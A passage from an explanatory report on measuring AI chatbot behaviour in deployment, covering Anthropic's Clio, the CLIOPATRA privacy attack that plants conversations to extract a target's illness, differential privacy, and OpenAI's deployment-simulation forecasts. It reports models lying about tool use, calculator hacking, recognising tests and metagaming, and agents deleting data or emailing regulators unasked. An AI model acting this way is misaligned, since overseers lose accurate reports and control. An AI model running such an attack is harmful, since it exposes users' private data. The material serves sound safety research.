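To test the whole process, Tamkin and colleagues generated 19,476 artificial conversations in 15 languages on 20 known topics. Clio put 94% of them under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing, and accuracy stayed above 92% in every language. On a second artificial set, about objectionable topics such as making illegal drugs, accuracy was 84%. Reviewers checked 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. The most common error was leaving out some of the requests in a long conversation. On average, about 3% of the conversations in a cluster did not clearly belong there.

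These figures apply to questions about topic. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026), the original tests did not validate questions that ask Claude to judge a model's behaviour or a user's emotional state. Answers to such questions can easily mislead. When asked what the chatbot did wrong, Claude will name some fault, however small, in every conversation unless the researcher allows it to answer "nothing notable". Cluster descriptions also tend to give the worst interpretation of behaviour, partly because Clio's instructions favour clear descriptions of harm. They can label ordinary agreement with a user "uncritical sycophancy".

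Cluster size is also a poor measure of prevalence. Two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of Claude.ai conversations cover several topics. The company recommends measuring prevalence with classifiers that have fixed categories, and using clusters to see what each category contains.

Protecting privacy makes mistakes harder to find, because researchers can't read the conversations behind a strange result. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes how three outside teams first tried their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations where they could check the answers. Some questions that worked well there produced misleading categories on Claude's traffic, which includes less casual and creative use. Anthropic withheld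 all the results for one question asked by a team at Oxford because it strongly suspected that the question's wording had distorted them.

### Misuse that no single conversation shows

When Anthropic uses Clio to enforce its rules, it switches off the minimum cluster sizes and the final privacy audit, and a few authorised staff can trace results back to accounts. The privacy tests of the research version therefore provide little evidence of how well these runs protect privacy.

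Clustering is particularly useful for finding coordinated abuse. Tamkin and colleagues report a large cluster in which many accounts asked for search-engine keywords on the same topic. None of the conversations broke Anthropic's rules on its own, but an investigation found that the accounts were working together to generate spam, and Anthropic removed them. Another cluster contained sexual role-play that many accounts had started with the same elaborate prompt structure. Because Clio compares meanings, it grouped some requests that a search for matching text would have missed.

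Anthropic also ran Clio when it expected surprises, such as after a new model gained the ability to operate a computer desktop in October 2024 and before that year's US elections. Its rules prohibit general campaigning, such as writing campaign material, and most of the election-related activity it removed was of this kind.

Clio can also find errors in existing safety classifiers. Tamkin and colleagues had Claude score 500,000 conversations from 1 to 5 for how concerning they were, then compared each cluster's average score with the share that the safety classifiers had flagged. The two generally agreed, with a correlation of 0.71, and the disagreements pointed to possible errors. The classifiers often wrongly flagged conversations about statistics for fighting monsters in Dungeons & Dragons and requests for help with résumés, perhaps because résumés are full of personal details. They often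 missed translations of sexually explicit text. In a cluster of requests for uncensored novels with extreme sexual and violent content, they flagged 60% of the conversations.

This comparison assumes that Claude's score is correct. The score ranked 200 conversations much as human reviewers did, but if Claude and the safety classifiers miss the same kind of harm, they will not disagree and the comparison will not reveal it. Clustering also misses isolated events, such as one person seeking help with a weapon. Tamkin and colleagues accept that Clio cannot prove that a behaviour is absent.

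### Disempowerment in Claude conversations

*Who's in Charge?* (Sharma et al.) combines classifiers with clustering to study "situational disempowerment" in 1.5 million Claude conversations. People are disempowered in this sense to the extent that their beliefs about reality are inaccurate, their value judgments do not reflect their own values, or their actions do not fit those values. Losing a skill does not by itself count as disempowerment. For example, someone who has forgotten how to navigate by the stars but owns a GPS receiver is no less empowered.

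Transcripts seldom show actual disempowerment, so the researchers mainly measure the potential for it, which they compare to a doctor's power over a patient. The doctor controls the prescriptions and explains the illness, and so could harm the patient. Whether harm follows depends on whether the doctor acts in what the patient considers their best interest.

| Type | What creates the potential | Conversations with severe potential | Signs that it became actual | Conversations with such signs |
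|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reality distortion | The chatbot could leave the user with false beliefs | 0.076% | The user adopts a false belief or acts on it | 0.048% |
| Value judgment distortion | The user hands moral judgments to the chatbot | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | The user regrets or resents adopting its judgment | None detected |
| Action distortion | The user hands over decisions or actions that involve values | Between 0.01% and 0.076% | The user regrets acting on its advice or sending its words | 0.018% |

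The first pass removed irrelevant conversations. It also removed those in which the user had malicious intent, because the researchers did not think a chatbot should empower such users. In the second pass, the grader looked for actual disempowerment only where it had already found moderate or severe potential. The 0.018% figure for action distortion represents about 270 conversations, from a pool of at least 13,000. If the grader wrongly saw regret in 2% of that pool, those errors alone could produce the whole figure, and its close agreement with human ratings doesn't rule out an error of this size.

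Sharma and colleagues then had Claude describe the behaviour in the conversations it had rated moderate or severe, and clustered the descriptions. For reality distortion, this gave 132 clusters covering 7,200 conversations. In these, the chatbot confirmed what users already believed, for instance that relatives and intelligence agencies were stalking them, more often than it invented facts, which it seldom did. Users built on each confirmation. In action distortion, a common pattern was for users to ask what to write to a romantic interest, send Claude's text unchanged and come back for the next message. These descriptions give a developer specific behaviour to correct, which a rate of 0.076% does not.

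The clusters also revealed a classifier error. One classifier was meant to detect users who treat Claude as an authority, but some of its clusters contained users who demanded that Claude call them "Master".

Because Anthropic keeps ordinary conversations for only a limited time, the researchers tracked the trend in more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated. The share with moderate or severe potential rose in 2025 but stayed below 10%. Riskier topics became more common, but the rate also rose within those topics, so the shift in topics does not explain the whole increase. A change in who gives feedback might still explain it. As models make fewer basic mistakes, fewer people complain about them, and emotional conversations make up more of the remaining feedback.

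Users gave above-average ratings to conversations with potential for harm and to those in which they had apparently adopted a false belief. Conversations with signs of actual action distortion got ratings well below average, but this is partly by definition, since regret is one of the signs.

These findings do not show how much harm Claude did. For values and actions, the grading scheme mostly records that a user delegated something, regardless of how good the advice was. Someone who asks whether a violent partner's behaviour is abuse and accepts a correct "yes" could count towards value judgment distortion. Someone who sends a message Claude wrote may have meant every word of it. To distinguish these cases from real harm, researchers would have to ask the users, follow them over time and compare them with similar people who had not consulted the chatbot. For this reason, Sharma and colleagues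 recommend interviews, analysis across several conversations and randomised trials.

### What summaries can reveal about a person

Detailed cluster descriptions are useful to researchers but may reveal something about an individual. To test for this, Tamkin and colleagues ran the privacy auditor on 5,000 conversations at different stages of processing. The auditor flagged private information in about 10% of the raw conversations, 1.5% of the individual summaries and none of the cluster summaries. It had correctly classified 98% of 1,237 test examples. Anthropic's page for users, *How does Clio analyze usage patterns while protecting user data?*, presents the company's testing as validation that Clio's outputs contain no identifiable private information.

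These tests measured accidental leaks. *CLIOPATRA* (Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz, 2026) examines what a deliberate attacker could extract. The attacker plants conversations in the logs, written to fall into the same cluster as the target's conversation and to make the summarising model repeat the target's details. A minimum cluster size is meant to protect people by grouping their conversations with those of many others, but the attacker's planted conversations count towards that minimum.

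The researchers ran the attack on their own copy of Clio, mixing 100 artificial medical conversations, one at a time, with 1,000 real ones from WildChat. The attacker's aim was to learn the target's disease. The researchers assumed that the attacker knew the target's age, gender and one symptom, as well as which models Clio used and its minimum cluster size. They also assumed that the attacker had a list of possible diseases and could read the published summaries.

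In the most widely quoted result, which used a copy of Clio running on the open model family Qwen, the attacker recovered the disease in up to 65% of cases and was almost never wrong. With Anthropic's models, an attacker who answered only when confident recovered the disease in 17% of cases and was never wrong. An attacker who always answered, and used a language model to interpret the summaries, was right in 39% of cases, compared with 22% for a guess based on the known details alone.

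Larger datasets gave much more protection. With Anthropic's models and an attacker who knew five symptoms, the confident attack succeeded against 26% of targets in a dataset of 1,000 conversations, 8% in one of 10,000 and 2% in one of 100,000. Annamalai and colleagues argue that even 2% is a serious breach, because a privacy system has to protect everyone, including people with unusual conversations.

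Clio's privacy auditor found no violations in 163 summaries from which the attack had correctly extracted a disease, and it gave more than half of them the top score. Its explanations cited the generic symptoms and the absence of names and places. These ratings are defensible on Clio's scale, since thousands of people may share an age, a gender and an illness. But a colleague who already knows that a certain 47-year-old man has trouble breathing could learn from such a summary that he has had lung cancer. Whether a detail identifies someone depends on what the reader already knows, and the auditor doesn't have that information.

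### Anthropic's reply

When Annamalai and colleagues reported the attack, Anthropic commented on how feasible their assumptions were, acknowledged the overall risk and described defences it was exploring, including better filtering of sensitive details and tighter access to Clio. In its August 2026 appendix, Anthropic discusses planted conversations without naming *CLIOPATRA* and judges the method possible but far too difficult for the reward. Anthropic publishes a study's sampling window only afterwards, so an attacker would not know when to plant the conversations. They would also have to be selected in random sampling, form a large enough cluster and pass automated and human review.

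Sampling is the strongest of these defences. Suppose a study draws 250,000 conversations from 100 million, or one in 400. To get 49 planted conversations into the sample, an attacker would need to plant about 19,600. The target's own conversation would still have only a one in 400 chance of being included, however many conversations the attacker planted.

Annamalai and colleagues reply that Anthropic now lets outsiders run studies, so these researchers, or people they know, could learn a study's design in advance. The appendix covers a malicious researcher who might design a study to extract private information, but not one who might also plant conversations.

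Anthropic also commissioned an audit from a privacy group at Imperial College London, which had two weeks to try to identify users from the summaries the company was about to publish. The group could not identify anyone, but it linked one cluster to a popular open-source project through distinctive wording. As a result, Anthropic plans to raise its minimum cluster sizes substantially. The audit is good evidence about the published summaries, but it could not test what planted conversations might have added to them, because the summaries already existed.

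An attack on a particular person through the live service therefore seems likely to take a lot of resources and be unreliable. But the protection comes mainly from the volume of traffic and secrecy about timing, and much less from the models that are supposed to remove or detect private details.

### Differential privacy

Differential privacy offers a guarantee that does not depend on a language model following its instructions. A method has this property if adding or removing any one conversation barely changes the probability of anything it might publish. Formally, let M be the method, let x and x′ be two sets of conversations that differ by one, and let E be any set of possible outputs. Then

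Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε (epsilon) sets the strength of the guarantee, and δ (delta) is a small allowance for exceptions. Leaving δ aside, one conversation can make an output at most about 1.1 times as likely at ε = 0.1, 2.7 times at ε = 1, and nearly 150 times at ε = 5.

The usual way to hide whether a particular conversation was counted is to add random noise to the total. Suppose 200 conversations mention bankruptcy, and one of them is Marta's. The system adds or subtracts a small random number before publishing the total. A reader who sees 201 can't be sure whether Marta's conversation was included, even if they planted the other 199.

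*Urania* (Liu, Cohen and colleagues, 2025), developed at Google, applies the idea to a system modelled on Clio. It adds noise when it chooses the centres of the clusters and again when it counts their members, and it skips clusters whose noisy count is too small. A language model then picks up to five keywords for each sampled conversation from a fixed list of about 200. Urania adds noise to the keyword totals and gives only the most frequent keywords to the model that writes the summary. That model receives neither the conversations nor any description of them, so an instruction planted in a conversation cannot reach it directly.

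Urania's privacy protection removes a lot of detail. Liu and colleagues ran Urania on a public set of chatbot conversations and measured how many of the topics found by a simplified, non-private version of Clio also appeared in Urania's summaries. Each ε value in the table is the total across all the steps.

| Privacy setting | Total ε | Topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No noise | No limit | 91% |
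| Very low | 17 | 72% |
| Low | 14 | 46% |
| Medium | 8 | 27% |
| High | 5 | 8% |

The number of clusters fell from about 3,700 at the very low setting to 300 at the high setting. When language models compared the summaries, they preferred Urania's in 62% to 70% of cases, but when they scored each kind separately, both averaged below 1.4 out of 5. Well-written summaries are also of little use to an auditor if they no longer include the topic of interest.

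The loss especially hinders a search for unknown problems, because a new problem usually starts small and the noise is designed to hide small clusters. The keyword list also limits the search. If the list contains "reviews" and "business" but no word for deception, Marta's cluster will look like ordinary marketing. Liu and colleagues tried updating the list from private conversations, but a word can be added only if it occurs often enough to pass a privacy test.

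Annamalai and colleagues also tried their attack on a version of Urania. With Anthropic's models and ε = 25, the share of the attacker's confident answers that were correct fell from 100% to 48%. At ε = 50, it was 65% with Anthropic's models and 100% with Qwen. In theory, both settings guarantee very little privacy, and the researchers chose them mainly for comparison with Clio's auditor. Even so, ε = 50 confused the attacker more than the auditor had, except with Qwen.

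Another option is to publish less text. According to Annamalai and colleagues, OpenAI's system for studying ChatGPT use removes identifying details, assigns labels from fixed lists and publishes only totals that cover at least 100 users. Labels give an attacker less to extract than free-form summaries, though unusual combinations of labels can still identify people. Fixed lists also again miss problems that nobody thought to include.

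Urania's guarantee covers one conversation at a time, but someone with a chronic illness may discuss it in dozens. For a person with ten conversations in the data, the effective ε is up to ten times as large, so a setting of 1 can become 10, and the factor e^ε can rise from 2.7 to about 22,000. Liu and colleagues leave protecting a user's whole history as an open problem.

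## Forecasts made before release and checked against real use

Classifiers and clusters show what a chatbot has already told people, but a provider deciding whether to release a new model needs similar figures in advance. Most pre-deployment tests cannot supply these figures, because testers choose prompts for their difficulty, regardless of how often people send them. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI tried to forecast the prevalence of various faults in a new model and then checked the forecasts against production traffic. The method, deployment simulation, takes conversations that users had with the previous model, replays them with the unreleased one, and measures how often the new model fails. The previous model's users therefore supply the mix of requests (the w's in the prevalence formula).

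### One conversation, replayed

One fault the study examines is calculator hacking, which first appeared in GPT-5.1. The model uses its web browser tool as a calculator but behaves as though it had searched the web, so the user gets what looks like a researched answer.

Suppose Tomas asks ChatGPT in January 2026, when it is running GPT-5.2, what eleven nights in a Lisbon hotel will cost with the city tax. OpenAI later wants to know how GPT-5.4 would handle such requests. The method for finding out has five steps.

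1. OpenAI draws user messages at random from recent conversations with the current model, Y. For each one, it keeps the conversation up to and including that message and deletes the rest. Tomas's question stays, and GPT-5.2's answer goes.
2. The unreleased model, X, writes the next reply in an environment that imitates the live product.
3. An automated audit searches the new replies for kinds of misbehaviour that are not yet on OpenAI's list.
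4. OpenAI adds any new kind to the list and fixes the grader's instructions for each category. The share of replies that the grader flags is the forecast. If GPT-5.4 did Tomas's sum in the browser and presented the result as something it had looked up, the grader should count one case of calculator hacking.
5. After release, the same graders label real conversations with X, and OpenAI compares the two rates.

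Williams and colleagues write r_c(X) for the prevalence of behaviour c once model X is in use, and r_c(X → Y) for its prevalence when X replies to conversation openings from Y's users. The forecast is then

r_c(X → Y) ≈ r_c(X)

The model that writes the replies comes before the arrow, and the model whose users supplied the openings comes after it. The forecast for GPT-5.4 is r_c(GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.2).

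The forecast and the later count both use a single chatbot reply as the unit. The same grader produces both, so a close match shows that the forecast predicted what the grader would flag, even if the grader is often wrong.

### What the study covered

The study used about 1.3 million ChatGPT conversations from August 2025 to March 2026. About 700,000 were with GPT-5.4, and about 200,000 were with each of three earlier models, GPT-5, GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. All four were the "Thinking" versions, which reason before they answer. For GPT-5.4, the team forecast 20 categories of misbehaviour. Eleven concern disallowed content or poor handling of sensitive subjects, such as hate speech or encouraging a user's delusions. The other nine mostly concern dishonest or evasive conduct, such as inventing the results of a tool. GPT-5 Thinking did the grading, and for this second group it also read the graded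 model's written reasoning, or "chain of thought".

OpenAI used only conversations from people who allow it to use their data to improve its models. It left out temporary chats, ChatGPT Enterprise accounts, its own employees, traffic from the API and its coding agent Codex, and any conversation with an attached file. The rates therefore describe only part of ChatGPT's traffic. If people switch to temporary chats for their most sensitive questions, the study missed many of the conversations in which a bad answer matters most. Outsiders don't have access to this traffic. They can replay public conversations instead, but the results are less accurate.

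The team made only the GPT-5.4 forecasts without knowing the outcome, because it applied the method to the earlier releases in retrospect. It registered its first GPT-5.4 forecasts publicly on 6 March 2026, before the release. After the release it made the replay environment more realistic, and on 20 April it registered new forecasts, a day before anyone on the team looked at the results. The main forecasts were therefore made without knowledge of the outcome, but not entirely before the release. The team later found two mistakes in the figures it compared its forecasts with, and correcting each one made deployment simulation look worse.

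### Predicting whether a fault will become more common

The simplest use of a forecast is to predict whether a fault will become more or less common with the new model. Williams and colleagues compared deployment simulation with OpenAI's existing "Challenging Prompts" tests, which are real conversations in which earlier models misbehaved. The tests cover nine categories of disallowed content, and there were three model changes from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4, which gave 27 comparisons.

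In 13 of them, the real rate rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5. Deployment simulation predicted the right direction in 12 of the 13 (92%), and the difficult prompts did so in 7 (54%). Three of the six misses by the difficult prompts concerned extremist content. Every model had a perfect score on those prompts, so the test could not register any change, but in real use the rate rose from about 0.1 to 2 per 100,000 replies with GPT-5.1, fell with GPT-5.2 and rose again with GPT-5.4. Deployment simulation missed only on sexual content in GPT-5.2, where it predicted a fall of about a third and the real rate rose by about two thirds.

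The advantage disappears for smaller changes. In the other 14 comparisons, deployment simulation was right 8 times and the difficult prompts 9 times, both close to chance. A provider cannot know before release which changes will be large, so the 92% overstates how much it can trust any one forecast. Over all 27 comparisons, deployment simulation was right in 74% and the difficult prompts in 59%.

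### Predicting the rate itself

Deployment simulation also forecasts a rate, which is harder to get right. The table shows some of the GPT-5.4 forecasts, with the real GPT-5.2 rates for reference. All figures are cases per 100,000 replies.

| Behaviour | GPT-5.2, real use | GPT-5.4, forecast | GPT-5.4, real use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lying about tools | 65.0 | 198.2 | 206.8 |
| Asking for needless confirmation | 45.0 | 22.6 | 17.6 |
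| Sexual content | 88.7 | 92.1 | 110.2 |
| Harassment | 56.0 | 36.5 | 63.4 |
| Fabricated facts | 267.7 | 127.2 | 322.3 |
| Encouraging emotional reliance | 12.6 | 10.6 | 32.1 |
| Calculator hacking | 11.0 | 1.7 | 35.2 |

OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) reports that the median forecast was wrong by a factor of 1.5. Across 60 pairs of category and release, the forecasts and the real rates had a correlation of 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, where a forecast of double the true rate counts as the same error whether the behaviour is rare or common.

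These results are less impressive than they sound, because fabricated facts are many times more common than extremist content in all of these models, and any forecast that reflects this will correlate well with the outcome. Assuming that GPT-5.4 would behave like GPT-5.2 would have worked about as well as deployment simulation. Calculated from the published GPT-5.4 rates, the correlation is about 0.88 for deployment simulation and 0.87 for this assumption, and the median error is about a factor of 1.5 for both.

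The data did not support the team's registered hypothesis that deployment simulation would beat this assumption. The registered test scored each forecast by how improbable it made the observed number of cases, then averaged the scores over the 20 categories. Deployment simulation had the better score in 11 categories, but its average was slightly worse (p = 0.66). The scoring gives common behaviours the most weight. Deployment simulation gained a lot by predicting the rise in lying about tools, but lost slightly more on fabricated facts, where it forecast less than half the real rate, which had hardly changed since GPT-5.2.

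Williams and colleagues attribute the result to many rates barely moving and to a constant bias in the replay, which hurts accuracy most when a rate has not changed. The errors fit this explanation. Deployment simulation came closer to the real rate in 8 of the 11 categories that changed by a factor of at least 1.5, but in only 3 of the 9 more stable ones.

The assumption of no change is hard to beat on average, but it never predicts that a new model will behave worse. GPT-5.4 lied about its tools three times as often as GPT-5.2. Deployment simulation forecast this increase almost exactly, while the assumption of no change would have given OpenAI no reason to expect it. For deciding whether to release a model, this one forecast may be more useful than better average accuracy. However, deployment simulation also predicted a large fall in calculator hacking, and the rate tripled.

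There is moderate evidence that deployment simulation forecasts rates better than the difficult prompts do. Scores on those prompts are not rates, so the team converted them using the relationship between scores and real rates in the three earlier models. Deployment simulation then came closer to the real rates in 6 of 9 categories (p = 0.047). But the forecasts registered before the release gave p = 0.13, and the final calculation includes corrections the team made after seeing the outcomes, so Williams and colleagues do not treat the result as confirmed.

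### Why the calculator hacking forecast failed

The real rate of calculator hacking was 21 times the forecast, and chance is unlikely to explain the gap. If the team replayed about 200,000 openings, the forecast rate of 1.7 per 100,000 amounts to three or four flagged replies, while the real rate would have produced about 70.

Two other explanations are possible. The replay environment may have differed from the live product, or GPT-5.4's users may have held different conversations from GPT-5.2's. To separate them, the team also replayed GPT-5.4 on openings from its own users. Any difference between that replay and real use must come mainly from the environment, because the model and the source of the conversations are the same. The whole error is then the product of two ratios:

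r_c(5.4) / r_c(5.4 → 5.2) = [r_c(5.4) / r_c(5.4 → 5.4)] × [r_c(5.4 → 5.4) / r_c(5.4 → 5.2)]

The first ratio measures the error from the environment, and the second measures the error from changed conversations. With a perfect environment, the largest error in any category would have been a factor of about 2.5. The total error for calculator hacking was a factor of 21, so the environment must account for a factor of at least 8.

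The two errors can also cancel out. If the environment halves the rate of a behaviour and the older conversations double it, the forecast is accurate only by coincidence, and the same method may fail for the next model.

Williams and colleagues suspect the main cause was that they generated the replies through a different software pipeline from the one that serves ChatGPT's users. They have since fixed this. Calculator hacking misuses the browser tool, so it may be especially sensitive to how the replay sets up that tool, though the team has not identified the exact cause. The software around a model is also one reason API and app scores differ, and here it seems to have affected a forecast made by the company that runs both.

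Changes in users' conversations were the smaller problem in this study, but better engineering will not remove it. People ask different things in March than in December, and may ask more of a model they think is cleverer. A test that starts from the middle of a conversation also includes the older model's replies, which the new one might never have written. Rates also varied from week to week while a single model was in use, typically by more than they changed from one model to the next, although OpenAI was also editing its system prompts during those weeks. The researchers now think they should have used only the most recent conversations.

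Tools make replay harder because their results depend on the state of the world when they are used. A coding agent may edit files, query a database and send messages hundreds of times in one task. OpenAI cannot let an unreleased model do this on live systems, because it might cause the damage the test is meant to predict. Instead, the team had another language model imitate the tools' responses, using employees' past sessions with Codex. At first, a judge shown a real and a replayed session mistook the replay for the real one only 11.6% of the time. The team then gave the imitating model the original session, a copy of the code as it was at the time, a database of earlier tool responses and read-only access to some services. The figure then rose to 49.5%, close to the 50% expected if the judge could not tell the two apart.

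### Searching for faults that nobody has listed

Like Clio, the automated audit in the third step looks for problems that no grader yet covers. When the researchers ran it on a simulated release of GPT-5.1, it found calculator hacking, the only significant new kind of misalignment that the team knew of in ChatGPT's traffic over the whole period. OpenAI could therefore have known about the behaviour before users met it. This is a single success, however, and the audit was run in retrospect on a fairly common fault. The GPT-5.4 forecast shows that a replay can reveal a fault and still give a wrong estimate of how common it will be in a later model.

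The team also predicted that no new kind of misalignment would occur in more than about 0.003% of GPT-5.4's replies, and an audit of about 700,000 real conversations found none. A new fault occurring at that rate would appear about 20 times in a sample this size, and almost certainly at least 10 times. The conclusion depends on the researchers' assumption that the audit would detect any fault that appears 10 times.

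### Forecasts since the study

OpenAI has continued to use the method, with some changes. The *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026), the safety report that accompanied the July release, compares a simulation of the new model, GPT-5.6 Sol, with one of the old model, GPT-5.5. Flaws in the replay should affect both and partly cancel out. The comparison predicted about the same amount of disallowed content overall, with 40% more sexual content and roughly 40% fewer bad responses on mental health. OpenAI counted a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time. It did not adjust for the number of categories, so about two in every 20 comparisons would be expected to pass by chance even if nothing had changed.

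The replay method had become more accurate. When OpenAI replayed GPT-5.5 on its own users' conversations, the median error was a factor of 1.2 for disallowed content and 1.5 for misaligned behaviour, though some of the errors for misaligned behaviour were still too large to be noise. The simulation of GPT-5.6 Sol showed no calculator hacking, but this is only mildly reassuring because an earlier version of the method had missed about 95% of it.

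OpenAI did not check its GPT-5.5 forecasts against real use. It had changed its pipeline so much since making them that it considered a fair comparison infeasible, and it promised to prioritize such checks in future. Improving a forecasting method can make it impossible to grade the forecasts made with the previous version. At that point, GPT-5.4 was still the only release for which OpenAI had checked blind forecasts against ChatGPT traffic.

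A forecast of use by OpenAI staff was more accurate. Simulations of Codex sessions predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would take actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting cloud data without asking, more often than the old model. Monitoring of employees' real sessions showed an increase of similar size. Some of the conversation openings used in the simulations came from staff already using an early version of GPT-5.6 Sol, which made forecasting easier than if they had all come from users of the old model.

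### When a model recognises a test

Replaying real conversations also reduces evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, which has become a bigger problem as models have improved. A model that recognises a test may behave better than it would with a real user, or more carelessly because it believes nothing is at stake. According to *Metagaming matters for training, evaluation, and oversight* (Schoen and Nitishinskaya, 2026), such awareness has already influenced the results of alignment tests.

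When a model suspects it is being tested, the cause of the suspicion affects how well the test predicts real use. *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026), which draws on real coding sessions at the UK AI Security Institute, separates suspicion caused by the task from suspicion caused by the environment. A model may suspect a test because the question looks like an exam problem. Students paste exam problems into chatbots every day, so the model will be equally suspicious in real use and the test remains a fair guide. If the clue is an oddly empty folder or an implausible email address, the suspicion arises only in the test, and the result may not carry over.

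Williams and colleagues used GPT-5.2 to produce the replies and, in separate runs, to judge them. To measure awareness, they asked the judge whether a conversation came from a test or real use. They also searched the chain of thought for statements that the model was in an alignment test, and for "metagaming", meaning any reasoning about how someone will grade or monitor the model.

| Source of the conversation | Judged to be a test | Mentions an alignment test | Metagaming |
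|---|---|---|---|
| Real use of ChatGPT | 5.38% | 0.018% | 0.12% |
| Deployment simulation | 5.12% | 0.007% | 0.076% |
| Tests for scheming | 99.99% | 26.80% | 61.87% |
| Tests for reward hacking (gaming the grading of a task) | 100% | 1.20% | 76.03% |
| SWE-Bench (coding problems) | 100% | 0% | 29.06% |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 99.93% | 0% | 1.46% |

By all three measures, the simulated conversations resemble real ones far more than the alignment tests do. The judge detected the tests almost perfectly, but it relied mostly on obvious signs of format, such as exam-style questions or a request for a file called solution.py. Most of the real conversations it mistook for tests came from people trying out the chatbot or asking for help with schoolwork.

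These were also favourable conditions for deployment simulation, because GPT-5.2 was continuing its own conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a harder case, in which OpenAI replayed 54,218 of its employees' Codex tasks with simulated tools. GPT-6 Astra's reasoning showed awareness of a test in 9.6% of them, compared with 2.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol on the same tasks and 0.76% in the original sessions. Several older models had produced the original sessions, so part of the gap may reflect a greater tendency in GPT-6 Astra to identify situations as tests, and the rest a less convincing replay.

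OpenAI puts more weight on another result, in which GPT-5.6 Sol, acting as judge, compared real and replayed sessions and mistook the replay for the real one 42.6% of the time. Its difficulty in telling them apart is some evidence of the replay's quality, but weaker evidence of what Astra can detect.

The question matters because Astra did better than GPT-5.6 Sol in the simulation, with 34 flags for serious misbehaviour compared with 73. When OpenAI excluded every task in which either model had voiced a suspicion, Astra still had about 57% fewer flags, so voiced suspicion does not explain the improvement. Suspicions that Astra did not voice might still explain it, and OpenAI reports that Astra's chain of thought reveals less about its misbehaviour than earlier models' did.

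Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, tested Astra in artificial scenarios and found that 41% to 51% of samples expressed awareness of being tested, depending on how long the model reasoned. Apollo concluded that low rates of misbehaviour in these scenarios were not substantial evidence for or against the model's alignment. *GPT-6 Astra The System Card Alignment and What Comes Next*, a critical reading of OpenAI's report, goes further, treating some of the apparently better behaviour as a possible warning sign.

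### Making artificial tests more realistic

Some behaviour is too rare or too dangerous to wait for in ordinary conversations, so evaluators also try to make invented scenarios more convincing. In *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds*, Ahlqvist, Guan and colleagues (2026) worked with Petri, a system in which one language model invents a situation for the model under test and imitates the user and any tools.

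In their first technique, the inventing model drafts four versions of its next move. A copy of the model under test points out anything in each draft that suggests a test, and the inventing model revises each draft twice. The copy then picks the most realistic version. The second technique runs the model under test inside the software of a real coding agent, such as Claude Code, so it receives the same instructions and tool descriptions as in ordinary use.

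To measure realism, the researchers showed the model under test one artificial and one real transcript and asked which was more realistic. If the imitation were perfect, the model would choose the artificial transcript half the time. The first technique raised that share from 10% to 26% for Claude Sonnet 4.6 and from 14% to 23% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. GPT-5.5 (1% to 6%) and Claude Opus 4.8 (2% to 7%) still identified the artificial transcript more than nine times in ten. In coding scenarios, the second technique raised the share from 9% to 21% for Sonnet 4.6 but only from 2% to 3% for Opus 4.8. Combining the two techniques worked better than using either alone.

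The same model refines the scenarios and judges the results, which may exaggerate the gains. But fewer suspicions also appeared in the models' output during the tests, which suggests the improvement is real. The best of these scenarios are still much easier to recognise as tests than OpenAI's replayed conversations.

Making the scenarios more realistic also changed what the tests found. GPT-5.5 had scored badly in the original scenarios partly because it took drastic steps nobody had requested, such as emailing a regulator. The realistic versions rarely prompted such steps, and its score improved. Sonnet 4.6 did worse in the realistic versions. It had refused openly harmful requests in the original scenarios, but it more often went along with harm that was part of routine work. An evaluator who used only the original scenarios would have worried about the wrong behaviour in both models.

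However, scenarios revised for realism drift away from the subject they were meant to test. When Ahlqvist and colleagues used a similar amount of computing on longer conversations instead, they drew out more bad behaviour, though in less believable settings. They conclude that longer tests are better at provoking misbehaviour as long as models rarely game their tests, and that realism becomes more important if gaming is a concern.

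### Rare failures and long conversations

Deployment simulation cannot replace tests with difficult prompts. OpenAI does not expect it to measure behaviours that occur in fewer than one in 200,000 messages. If a chatbot gives someone usable help with a weapon once in 10 million conversations, a simulation of a million conversations has less than a one in ten chance of containing a case. A tester who writes 500 requests for such help can see in an afternoon how the model responds. For a harm this severe, the provider mainly needs to know whether a user can persuade the model to help.

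The two methods can also give different results for the same model. On difficult prompts about gore, GPT-5.6 Sol gave acceptable replies 71% of the time, compared with 80% for GPT-5.5, but the simulation found no significant change in gore. Both results can be right if few people ask for such material in the ways that cause trouble, because the test covers only the replies those people would receive, while the simulation covers users as a whole.

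Williams and colleagues suggest that later versions could sample risky conversations more heavily and correct for this in the estimate, as Pinterest does with images. This would help with rare failures among requests people already make, but not with a new feature, because no earlier conversation shows how people will use or abuse it.

The other main limitation is that the new model writes only one reply. Suppose a user comes to believe, over forty messages, that a neighbour is spying on them. If OpenAI replays the fortieth message, the new model is given 39 earlier exchanges in which the older model may have calmed the user or encouraged the belief. The simulation shows how the new model responds at that point, but not whether it would have led the user there itself, or what the user would have done after its reply.

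In preliminary experiments, Williams and colleagues found that simulating several turns did not meaningfully improve their estimates. That may hold for faults completed within one reply, such as calculator hacking, but it is less convincing for harms that build up gradually. GPT-5.4 encouraged emotional reliance at three times the forecast rate. This is weak evidence that the behaviour depends on the model's own earlier replies, because a poor replay environment could have produced the same error.

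OpenAI tests separately for harms that develop gradually, using long conversations with simulated users. According to OpenAI, these conversations are deliberately difficult, and their error rates do not represent average traffic. The tests can show whether a new model handles long conversations better or worse than the old one, but they do not forecast how many users will be affected.

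## Conversation logs that outsiders can study

Log-based classifiers, Clio and deployment simulation all need conversations that the provider holds. Outside researchers instead run free chatbots and publish what people type, collect conversations that users have posted online, ask users to donate their chat histories, or seek transcripts from people who say a chatbot harmed them. These conversations are real, but a rate measured in such a collection can differ greatly from the rate among all users, because people who take part differ from other users.

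The prevalence formula can show the size of the problem. As before, w is each kind of conversation's share of real use and r the failure rate on it. Let s be the chance that a conversation of that kind ends up in the collection. The prevalence in the collection is then

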